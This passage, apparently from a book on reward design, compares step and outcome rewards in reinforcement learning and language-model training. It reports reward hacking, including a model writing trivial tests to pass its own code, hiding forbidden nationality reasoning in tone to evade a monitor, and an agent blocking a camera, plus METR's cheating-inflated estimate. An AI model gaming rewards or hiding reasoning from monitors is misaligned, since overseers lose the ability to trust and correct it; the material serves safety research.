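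### When step rewards preserve the best behavior

Suppose a designer pays 1 for success and *b* for each step that her checker approves. In one attempt, the program takes five approved steps and fails, earning 5*b*. In another, it takes one approved step and succeeds, earning 1 + *b*. The failure earns more whenever

5*b* > 1 + *b*, or *b* > 0.25.

At *b* = 0.3, the failure earns 1.5 and the success earns 1.3. This can happen even if the checker made no mistakes and all five steps were sensible. Because the step rewards add up, a program can earn more by taking steps than by finishing. If a failed attempt can contain 20 more approved steps than a successful one, the limit on *b* falls to 0.05. If it can contain any number, no positive *b* is safe.

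Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give a general condition. Take any point in an attempt, with everything that has happened so far as the history *h*. Each available action has an outcome value, which is the best expected final result the learner could still achieve after taking it. It also has a process value, which is the best expected total of step rewards from that point on. Let *A*ₒ(*h*) be the set of actions with the highest outcome value and *A*ₚ(*h*) the set with the highest process value. Every behavior that maximizes the process reward also maximizes the outcome if and only if

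*A*ₚ(*h*) ⊆ *A*ₒ(*h*) for every history *h*.

The condition requires every action that is best under the step rewards to also be best for the outcome. If this holds after every history, a learner that maximizes the process reward can only choose actions that are best for the outcome. If it fails after some history, the learner may choose an action that is not. A tie for best under the step rewards breaks the condition if one of the tied actions is worse for the outcome, because the learner may choose that one.

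The condition doesn't require the step rewards to equal the value of the result or to rank the bad actions correctly. They can also favor one good method over another that works equally well. But they must not favor a good method over a better one, and this is hard to guarantee when results are uncertain. Suppose a direct method succeeds 60 percent of the time and has one approved step, while a longer method succeeds 50 percent of the time and has three. The expected reward is 0.6 + *b* for the direct method and 0.5 + 3*b* for the longer one. The learner will prefer the longer, worse method once *b* exceeds 0.05, a fifth of the earlier limit.

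A designer might try to fix this by rewarding steps only in attempts that succeed. The two methods are then worth 0.6(1 + *b*) and 0.5(1 + 3*b*), and the limit on *b* rises to about 0.11. This removes the reward for elaborate failures, but it still favors long successes over short ones.

Wu and colleagues also show how much error a process reward can have and still be safe. If the best action beats every worse one by at least some margin in outcome value, the reward is safe as long as process and outcome values always differ by less than half that margin. In the example with two methods, the margin is 0.1 and the longer method's value is off by 3*b*, so any *b* below about 0.017 is guaranteed to be safe. This guarantee is cautious, since the true limit is 0.05. Still, it implies that step rewards need the most care where good and bad choices are nearly equal in outcome value.

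A designer would need to know the best action after every history to check the condition exactly. This amounts to Ouchi's perfect knowledge of the transformation process, and with it she could show the learner what to do. In practice, she can check the condition only on cases she can solve.

Wu and colleagues built a small task in which they could solve every case. A model has to guess a hidden answer, and can first consult tools that give imperfect clues. The more it uses the tools, the smaller its reward for a correct guess. The researchers rewarded one group of models for the final result and another for immediate progress at each step. The first group behaved most like the best possible plan, while the second behaved most like a shortsighted rule based only on the value of the next clue.

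They then varied how much later progress counted toward each step's reward. When none counted, the step reward often favored the wrong action. Violations of the condition became less common as the share increased, and disappeared when it was between 0.90 and 0.95. The trained models' behavior changed along with the reward. A step's value depends on what it makes possible later, so a designer who scores each step by its immediate benefit can teach the wrong plan even if every benefit is measured correctly.

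Wu and colleagues found the same contrast between outcome and one-step rewards in a small pretrained language model that read descriptions of the tools in ordinary English. The tasks were simple and the researchers wrote the checkers by hand. They say their results don't establish what happens when a checker makes arbitrary mistakes or is itself a trained model. The condition describes the best behavior under a reward, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find that behavior.

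### Paying for progress and taking the payment back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to reward progress without changing the best behavior. The designer gives each situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which expresses how promising she thinks it is. When the learner moves from *s* to *s*′, it receives an extra reward of

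*F* = *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where *γ* is the discount rate, the factor by which each later step's reward counts for less. With *γ* = 1, the learner gains when it moves to a more promising situation and loses the same amount if it moves back.

In the five-step example, the designer could set the potential to 0.3 times the number of approved steps so far, and to zero when the attempt ends. The failing attempt then gains 0.3 five times and loses 1.5 at the end, while the successful attempt gains 0.3 once and loses it at the end.

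| Reward | Five approved steps, then failure | One approved step, then success |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0 | 1 |
| Outcome plus 0.3 per approved step | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Outcome plus potential-based shaping | 0 | 1 |

The intermediate potentials cancel, so the total is the outcome minus the starting potential, which doesn't depend on what the learner does. The designer can use any *b*, but she has to set the final potential to zero, as Wu and colleagues do. Otherwise the learner can keep the reward it collected in a failed attempt.

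Without this deduction, a learner can collect reward by going around in circles. Klassen (2016), in slides presenting the work of Ng and colleagues, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 account of a simulated bicycle rider that learned to do this. The rider was rewarded for riding toward its goal and not penalized for riding away. A potential based on the distance to the goal would have subtracted reward during the second half of each circle.

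Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures like this to added rewards that aren't based on a potential. They also prove that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other kind of added reward is safe for every task unless the designer knows more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends their result by describing the full set of changes to a reward that leave the best policies the same.

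Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, linked this method to Sutton and Barto's advice about where to put prior knowledge. Many learning programs keep Q-values, which estimate the future reward from taking each action in each situation. Wiewiora compared a learner that receives the shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with each Q-value raised by the potential of its situation. Given the same experiences, the two change their Q-values by the same amounts, and under almost all the usual rules for choosing actions, they choose each action with the same probability. A potential therefore works like a set of initial estimates, which the learner can correct with experience.

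A designer who chooses a poor potential risks slow learning. Wiewiora notes that a learner whose starting estimates are too low may take exponentially longer to reach a goal as the task grows. If she chooses a poor step bonus instead, she risks teaching the wrong behavior, however long the training lasts.

Shaping helps only if the learner uses the timing of rewards. Some ways of training language models add up the reward for a whole attempt, compare the total with those of other attempts at the same problem, and give every part of the attempt the same credit. With no discounting, the potentials cancel in the total, so shaping changes nothing. The designer then needs a training method that credits individual steps, or some other way to convey what she knows.

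### A checklist for the designer

The designer should go through these checks in order, and stop at the first that gives her a reward she can use.

1. Define the result and find a way to score it. Keep a second, more careful measure for a small sample of attempts, and never train on it. If she can't score the result, she can't tell whether a step reward is working.
2. Let the learner try the task without step rewards. If it succeeds in 20 of 1,000 attempts, there are successes to learn from, and she should try the outcome reward alone. The exception is a task in which a failure during training does serious harm, as in Ouchi's Apollo example. There she needs something that can stop a bad step.
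3. If the learner almost never succeeds, write the proposed step as a rule and apply it to attempts that have already finished, including some by people or by other programs. She should compare success rates with and without the step, as the boiler-repair firm did, and look closely at attempts that succeeded without it.
4. Try to beat the rule. She should work out the largest total a failed attempt could earn and the smallest total for a success, then write some deliberately bad attempts that repeat a step, pad the work or undo and redo something. If any of them scores higher than an honest success, she should lower the step reward or use a potential.
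5. Train briefly with and without the step reward and compare the results on problems she didn't use to design it. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, used short runs to screen rewards for a small language model, and a random set of five cut its score on math problems from 0.609 to 0.047 out of 1. They ranked the rewards on the same test questions they reported, which probably flatters the winners.
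6. Keep the step reward only while it raises the success rate. She should remove it in a copy of the program now and then, to see whether it still does.

The clearest sign that she didn't know the method is that the step score rises during training while the success rate stays flat. A bad checker could cause the same pattern, so she can ask people to review a sample of approved attempts. Suppose the checker approves 200 attempts, and reviewers find that the program carried out the step in only 80 of them. If 48 of those 80 succeeded, against 18 of the other 120, the step looks useful and the checker is bad. If both groups succeeded about equally often, the step does little and a better checker won't help.

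If the best attempts leave out the step, or the program succeeds more often once she stops rewarding it, the rule is holding the program back. She should also be suspicious if she has to keep adding exceptions to the rule, or if a small change in the size of the reward changes which method the program learns. Each exception may be reasonable, but a long list suggests that she is working out the method as she goes.

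A designer who knows something about the method, but not enough to reward it permanently, has several other ways to use it.

| What she knows | How to use it |
|---|---|
| People can do the task, but no one can say which steps matter | Have the learner copy their demonstrations, then reward the outcome |
| An existing program does the task passably | Use it as the starting policy, then reward the outcome |
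| She can recognize progress, but the learner almost never succeeds | Use a potential, or a step reward that she withdraws as successes become common |
| The step is part of what she wants, such as not breaking the vase | Reward or require it permanently |
| Nobody knows what works | Reward the outcome if attempts are cheap, and study the successes |

Demonstrations suit a sales manager who recognizes a good conversation but can't write down what made it good. A learner that only copies will also copy its teachers' mistakes, so the outcome reward that follows must be strong enough to correct them. Similarly, a designer who heavily penalizes the learner for departing from its starting policy is in effect rewarding the old method.

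The psychologist B. F. Skinner trained animals by first rewarding behavior they already showed, then gradually requiring something closer to what he wanted. A designer can do the same by rewarding the first correct step until the learner takes it reliably, then only the first two steps together, and finally only success. If the success rate collapses when she withdraws the step reward, she may have withdrawn it too early, or the learner may have learned to collect the reward without learning the task. Restoring it for a while and withdrawing it more slowly should show which, because more practice helps only if she withdrew it too early.

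## Rewarding steps or answers in language model training

Mathematics is a good test of these ideas for language models, because a designer can measure the result and see the behavior. A computer can compare a final answer with the correct one using very little computation. The model also writes out its reasoning (its chain of thought), so someone who knows the subject can judge each line. In Ouchi's table this is the Apollo case, except that a wrong answer harms nobody. He would advise using the easier control, which is checking answers. But a model that can't yet solve the problems may learn little from a reward for answers.

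### Answers and steps in grade-school problems

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches at DeepMind in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They used a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers.

They measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model gets wrong. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems in which at least one step of the reasoning is wrong. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model has to say how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly answered 12, but wrote in its reasoning that there are "2 days in a day".

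In the most outcome-based method, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, trained on the ones that reached the right answer, and repeated the process. In the most process-based method, it learned to imitate solutions that people had written. At test time, the model again wrote 96 solutions, and the researchers either took the most common answer or used a reward model, a second model trained to score solutions. One reward model learned from whether final answers were right. The other, a process reward model, learned from people who had marked the first serious mistake in each of 1,560 solutions.

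| Training | How the final solution was chosen | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Scorer trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Scorer trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Scorer trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

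Training on steps and training on final answers produced correct answers at nearly equal rates, but final answers are far cheaper to supply. An answer takes up to four tokens (short pieces of text) per problem, while a worked solution takes hundreds. Human solutions helped a lot in getting the reasoning right. This fits the cost comparison that Eisenhardt recommends, provided that the designer knows whether she needs sound reasoning, as a tutoring company does, or only correct answers.

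The trace error rates are rough estimates. The 11.4 percent figure falls to 4.8 percent if both raters must agree that a step is wrong, and rises to 18 percent if one rater is enough. Raters disagreed this much about grade-school arithmetic, so step labels for harder work will probably be less reliable.

The scorer trained only on final answers also judged steps well. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85 percent of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognize a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer. They warn that this may be peculiar to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer. A program rewarded for high user ratings, for example, may do better by manipulating its users, and a scorer trained on those ratings would learn to give manipulation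 high scores.

### Why DeepSeek rewarded answers

In 2023 *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, made a stronger case for judging steps. They collected about 800,000 human judgments of single steps in solutions to competition problems. A scorer trained on these judgments picked out a correct solution for 78 percent of the test problems, compared with 72 percent for a scorer trained on final answers. They used the scorers to choose among finished solutions, not as a reward in training. *PRO-Step* (2026) points out that later research on process reward models has remained focused on formal reasoning, where logic can settle whether a step is correct.

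In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained mainly with outcome rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover DeepSeek's work, explains that an early version, R1-Zero, was rewarded using fixed rules that checked whether the answer matched the correct one or the code ran correctly, and whether the output had the right format. DeepSeek used a model trained to score outputs by people's preferences only in a later stage, which covered general requests as well as reasoning.

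DeepSeek tried process reward models early on and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists its reasons. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also thought that a trained step scorer would inevitably lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing better work, and would need repeated retraining. These reasons closely match the conditions in the theory: the behavior is hard to specify and evaluate, the measure is distorted, and the information system is expensive.

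DeepSeek used its prior knowledge in other ways. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so the researchers first trained R1 on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. This follows Sutton and Barto's advice to put prior knowledge in the starting policy. The researchers also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered its performance. Like the robot arm's penalty for jerky movements, this reward requires no knowledge of how to solve a problem.

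R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks, so outcome rewards can produce strong reasoning in a large model. This result is weaker evidence against step rewards in general, because DeepSeek abandoned its own attempts at them early, and a better scorer might have worked.

### Copying the steps from a worked solution

A small model might benefit more from step rewards, since it succeeds less often. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, July 2026) tested this with a model of half a billion parameters, again on GSM8K. Only the reward differed between training runs. The outcome reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. The step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the problem's written solution, with a penalty for attempts more than 1.5 times as long as that solution.

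They counted correct answers on 1,319 test problems and checked the reasoning in a sample of 45 for contradictions and unsupported jumps.

| Reward | Right answers | Sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.1% | 56% |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | not given |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.4% | not given |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |

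Rewarding steps raised the share of right answers by 10 percentage points more than rewarding answers did. Because the untrained model already solved a third of the problems, a designer following the checklist would have tried the outcome reward alone and kept it if it worked. It worked, but on this evidence she would have missed a better reward.

Rewarding only the steps made the model's reasoning worse. In the sample, only about 10 of its 45 solutions were soundly reasoned, compared with 18 for the model rewarded for answers and 25 before training. Its solutions were also the furthest in length from the written ones. The abstract claims the opposite on both points, crediting this model with more valid steps and solutions closer in length to the written ones. The researchers found that the model often repeated steps or contradicted itself. A small reward for the answer seems to have prevented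 this, since the 90/10 mixture did best on reasoning. The sample is too small to support fine distinctions, but a fall from 25 to 10 is unlikely to be chance.

Palandye and colleagues think the 10/90 mixture did worse than rewarding the answer alone because its two signals conflicted. The differences are a few points, so chance variation between training runs could also explain the result.

The designers' knowledge of the method came from the people who wrote the solutions in GSM8K. Each solution showed one good method, and the reward treated it as the only one. Suppose a written solution has five calculations. A five-step attempt that matches the first four and gets the last one wrong earns 0.8, while a correct five-step attempt that uses another method and matches only the final number earns 0.2. This breaks the ordering condition, under which the best action for the step reward must also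 be best for the outcome. Uesato and colleagues had tried a scorer trained on similar matches between intermediate numbers, and its final-answer error was 15.9 percent, against 14.1 percent for a scorer trained on human judgments.

A designer who has worked solutions could also train the model to imitate them first, as Uesato and colleagues did. For problems that nobody has solved, she has no solution to compare the model's steps with.

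### Rewarding steps only when every attempt fails

Many developers train models with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which scores each attempt against others at the same problem. If all the attempts fail, none scores above the average, so the model learns nothing from the reward. With eight attempts and a 1 percent chance of success on each, all eight fail 92 percent of the time.

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) measured how often a model fails every attempt at a problem. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did so on 46 percent of the problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and on 83 percent of those in a harder collection. After one pass through the training data, these figures had fallen only to 40 and 78 percent.

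Their method, published in May 2026, uses a process reward model to score the steps only if all attempts at a problem fail. If some succeed and others fail, the language model learns from the answers alone. Each scored step gets credit for its own score plus the scores of all the steps after it. If three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, their totals are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1. The method compares these totals with the average for the whole group.

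The researchers also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The table gives the 1.5-billion-parameter model's percentage of right answers on GSM8K, 500 problems from MATH, and AMC, an American high school competition.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71.1 | 39.8 | 15.1 |
| Step scores multiplied into one total | 31.2 | 14.2 | 3.6 |
| The same total, used only when every attempt fails | 71.0 | 39.6 | 25.3 |
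| VeriGate without the gate | 67.7 | 34.0 | 7.2 |
| VeriGate | 72.1 | 41.6 | 27.7 |

Most of the design's benefit comes from the gate. A model trained on step scores for every problem did much worse than one trained on answers, but the same scores did little harm when the gate restricted them to problems where the model could learn nothing from answers. The gate also automatically withdraws step rewards as successes become common.

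Agrawal and colleagues report that VeriGate improves on plain outcome rewards by an average of about 20 percent for the small model and 12 percent for one with 7 billion parameters. These are relative gains, and the averages over six sets of problems are only about 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. More than two-thirds of the 12 percent comes from one competition, AIME, where the larger model's score rose from 6.67 to 10 percent, equivalent to three right answers in 30 instead of two. Another outcome-only method, Dr. GRPO, beat VeriGate on MATH for the small model (44.4 percent against 41.6), although VeriGate's average was about a point higher.

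The knowledge of the method comes from a scorer that other researchers had trained. The scorer is least reliable where the gate uses it. Its scores matched correctness reasonably well on ordinary MATH problems, but it gave low scores to many correct solutions on the hardest collection. Prendergast raised the same concern about experimental surgery.

The researchers prove that a trick gains nothing if it multiplies every total in a group by the same factor or adds the same amount to each. But a stock phrase that raised every step's score by 0.1 would still favor longer attempts, because it would add 1.0 to the first total of a ten-step attempt and only 0.3 to that of a three-step attempt.

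They also checked the models with a second scorer that was not used in the reward. The model trained on step scores alone averaged 0.51 on the scorer it had trained with and 0.03 on the other, which is strong evidence that it had learned to get high scores from that one scorer. VeriGate averaged 0.20 and 0.14. But both models got fewer than 2 percent of the answers right in this comparison, so better-looking steps had not yet led to correct answers.

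### Learning about steps from answers

If a designer has no worked solutions and doesn't trust a step scorer, she can use final answers to find out which steps help. She has the model finish an attempt several times from just before a step and several times from just after it, and counts how often each set reaches the right answer. If a quarter succeed from before the step and three-quarters from after it, the step was probably useful. This is the boiler-repair firm's comparison, run automatically for each problem.

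Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention as a Compass*, used such restarts during training. Restarts take a lot of computation, so they chose two early points in each attempt that the model relied on heavily in its later reasoning. Over six sets of competition-style problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 57.2 percent, compared with 55.0 percent for GRPO that rewarded only final answers. For a larger model, the averages were 68.7 and 66.3 percent. The gains are modest, but the training required only a way to check answers.

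Success after a step doesn't prove that the step was right, because the model may recover from a mistake. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) make this objection to scorers that learn from restarts in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. The objection matters to a teacher who wants correct steps, but much less to someone who needs only the answer.

In September 2026 Fan and colleagues proposed TIPS, a method that trains a step checker without any information about which steps are right. The checker reads a problem and a finished solution, reasons in writing, labels each step right or wrong, and then judges whether the final answer is right. Its reward depends only on whether its judgment of the final answer is correct. But when that judgment is correct, training reinforces everything the checker wrote before it, including the step labels. If checking the steps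 carefully leads to better judgments of the final answer, careful checking becomes more common.

Checkers were tested on ProcessBench, where they must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The F1 score is high only if a checker does well on both faulty and sound solutions.

| Checker | Source of its knowledge about steps | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, before TIPS | General training | 60.3 |
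| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, after TIPS | 3,200 solutions marked right or wrong | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Restarts and a stronger model's labels | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Human step labels collected by Lightman's team | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | General training | 79.4 |
| o1-mini | General training | 87.9 |

The checkers started from different models, so the table does not isolate the effect of their sources of knowledge. The most reliable comparison is between the same model before and after TIPS, and that gain is very large.

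Fan and colleagues explain the result with an inequality about information, measured in bits. The checker's written thought must contain at least

*H*(*D* | *R*) − *H*(*P*ₑ) − *H*(*D* | *Y*, *R*)

bits of information about which steps are correct. The first term is how uncertain the verdict *D* remains after a first reading *R* of the solution. The second is the uncertainty that goes with the checker's error rate *P*ₑ. The third is how uncertain the verdict would still be if the checker knew the true label *Y* of every step.

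Suppose half the solutions are wrong and a first reading doesn't help identify them, so the first term is 1 bit. If the checker's verdict is wrong 10 percent of the time, the second term is about 0.47 bits. In mathematics the step labels nearly determine the verdict, so the third term is close to 0 and the thought must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. If the step labels left half a bit of uncertainty about the verdict, the minimum would drop to 0.03 bits, and training on verdicts would guarantee almost no information about the steps.

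The experiments fit this. When a model uses tools or looks things up, an attempt may fail because the model never took a necessary action, with no single step clearly wrong. On these tasks, TIPS raised the checker's accuracy at finding the first error only from 43.7 to 49.1 percent. One weaker model also found a shortcut in mathematics. Its verdicts kept improving, but its ability to find the wrong step peaked early and then declined.

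TIPS therefore draws its knowledge from what the model already knew about mathematics and from the close link between right steps and right answers. Training improved a checker's F1 by only 0.7 points when the checker had to give its labels without first reasoning in writing.

A checker that is better at finding errors may not be much better at picking correct solutions. Fan and colleagues had their checkers choose the best of eight solutions to each problem. The trained checker chose correctly 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 72.8 percent for the same model before training. These tests also don't show how well the checker would work as a reward. The solutions in a benchmark don't change in response to the checker, whereas a model in training would learn to produce whatever the checker approves, including errors it misses.

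*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does not use a trained scorer. Each operation in a program declares the types of its input and output, and ordinary code checks every step against the declaration. For example, if an operation should return a date, the check can reject a name. The check is hard to fool, but it is a weak test of quality because a wrong date would pass.

### When the result depends on conduct

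All these methods rely on an answer that a model can't easily fake, but other results are harder to score. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. In June 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR could not score the model's results without looking at how it had obtained them.

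This is an extreme form of the problem of distorted outcome measures, and training on the uncorrected score would have rewarded the cheating. The designer of an outcome reward therefore still has to know something about the process. She needs less than Ouchi's perfect knowledge, because an examiner can forbid copying without being able to solve the problems herself. But she has to recognize cheating when it happens, and a model may cheat in ways that nobody has thought of.

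Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to train without that ability. They were concerned with cheating that takes several steps, in which an early step that looks harmless makes a later reward easier to get. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because each step earns credit for all the rewards that follow it. MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, removes that credit. The training chooses each step *i* to maximize

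*r*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ,

where *r*ᵢ is the immediate reward and *A*ᵢ is an overseer's judgment of how much the step will help later. The overseer gives this judgment without seeing what the step leads to. Eisenhardt's well-informed board does something similar when it rewards an executive for a sensible project that may still fail.

In the first MONA experiment, a language model wrote tests for a piece of code and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, whether or not they were thorough. Suppose correct tests earn 0.9, and the model's code earns 0.5 for passing half of a thorough set or 1 for passing all of a trivial set. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so trivial tests lead to a total of 1.9 and thorough ones to 1.4. MONA leaves the code's reward out of the test-writing step, so both choices earn 0.9 there and the model has no reason to prefer trivial tests.

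The results followed this pattern in ten repetitions. Ordinary training produced simple tests and high rewards, but the code did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA produced lower rewards and better code. The model was already too good at these tasks to show much improvement, so the researchers had to tell it that it was a bad programmer, which they think affected how it learned.

In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to lend based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model stopped mentioning nationality but conveyed it through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant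 than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality then changed its decisions. With MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

This experiment shows the danger of rewarding what a model writes about its reasoning. The penalty didn't remove the forbidden reasoning, and the final reward trained the model to express it in a form the monitor missed. Farquhar and colleagues advise against combining a monitor's penalty with ordinary training over many steps unless the designer can tolerate hidden reasoning. As of September 2026, OpenAI says its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during training.

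The third experiment used a simple simulated world in which a program earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for each move. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. By pushing one box in front of the camera, the program could get both boxes into the hole and earn 2, which increased its total reward if it took fewer than 100 extra moves. A program that considered only its next step, guided by accurate approval, pushed in one box as intended. The further ahead a program planned for itself, the more likely it was to block the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the program had to plan further ahead to succeed at all, but they still found a setting at which it pushed in one box without blocking the camera.

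The approval must not depend on what happens after the step. In the loan task, the researchers tried letting an unchanging copy of the model finish the job and used the result as the approval. The model soon learned to signal nationality to the copy through its tone. MONA therefore excludes step scores that come from restarts, like those of Liu and colleagues. Such scores are fairly safe in mathematics, because the correct answer to a problem stays the same whatever the model writes along the way. But when an early step can influence the person or program that judges a later one, the scores reward that influence.

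MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the coding task, the model could still write code that recognized each test and returned the expected output. The designer has to keep steps small enough for the overseer to judge, which is harder when a model can do a lot of damage in one step.

The main drawback is that the model can learn only plans that the overseer recognizes as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, now known as Move 37, that expert players at first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would have found it difficult or impossible to learn such a move. Giving up such moves would have been pointless in Go, because the rules determine who has won.

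Some invented figures show when MONA is better than ordinary training. Suppose the best possible plan is worth 100, the best plan the overseer would approve is worth 80, and a plan that cheats is worth nothing. If ordinary training learns to cheat with probability *h* and otherwise finds the best plan, its expected value is 100(1 − *h*). Assuming MONA always finds the approved plan, it is better when *h* is above 0.2. If cheating instead does damage worth 300, the expected value of ordinary training is 100 − 400*h*, and MONA is better when *h* is above 0.05.

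Farquhar and colleagues thought in January 2025 that MONA was probably unnecessary for current systems, and that developers should first try to detect cheating and correct the reward. They expected that approach to stop working as models became better at hiding what they do. An overseer can also lose less performance under MONA by improving her own judgment. She could ask the model to explain a surprising step before she scores it, although the model might then persuade her to approve a bad one. She could also consult a team of researchers or a prediction market, where people bet on how useful a step will be. But traders who noticed the hidden signal in a loan summary would bet that it would be useful, and she would approve the cheating without understanding it.
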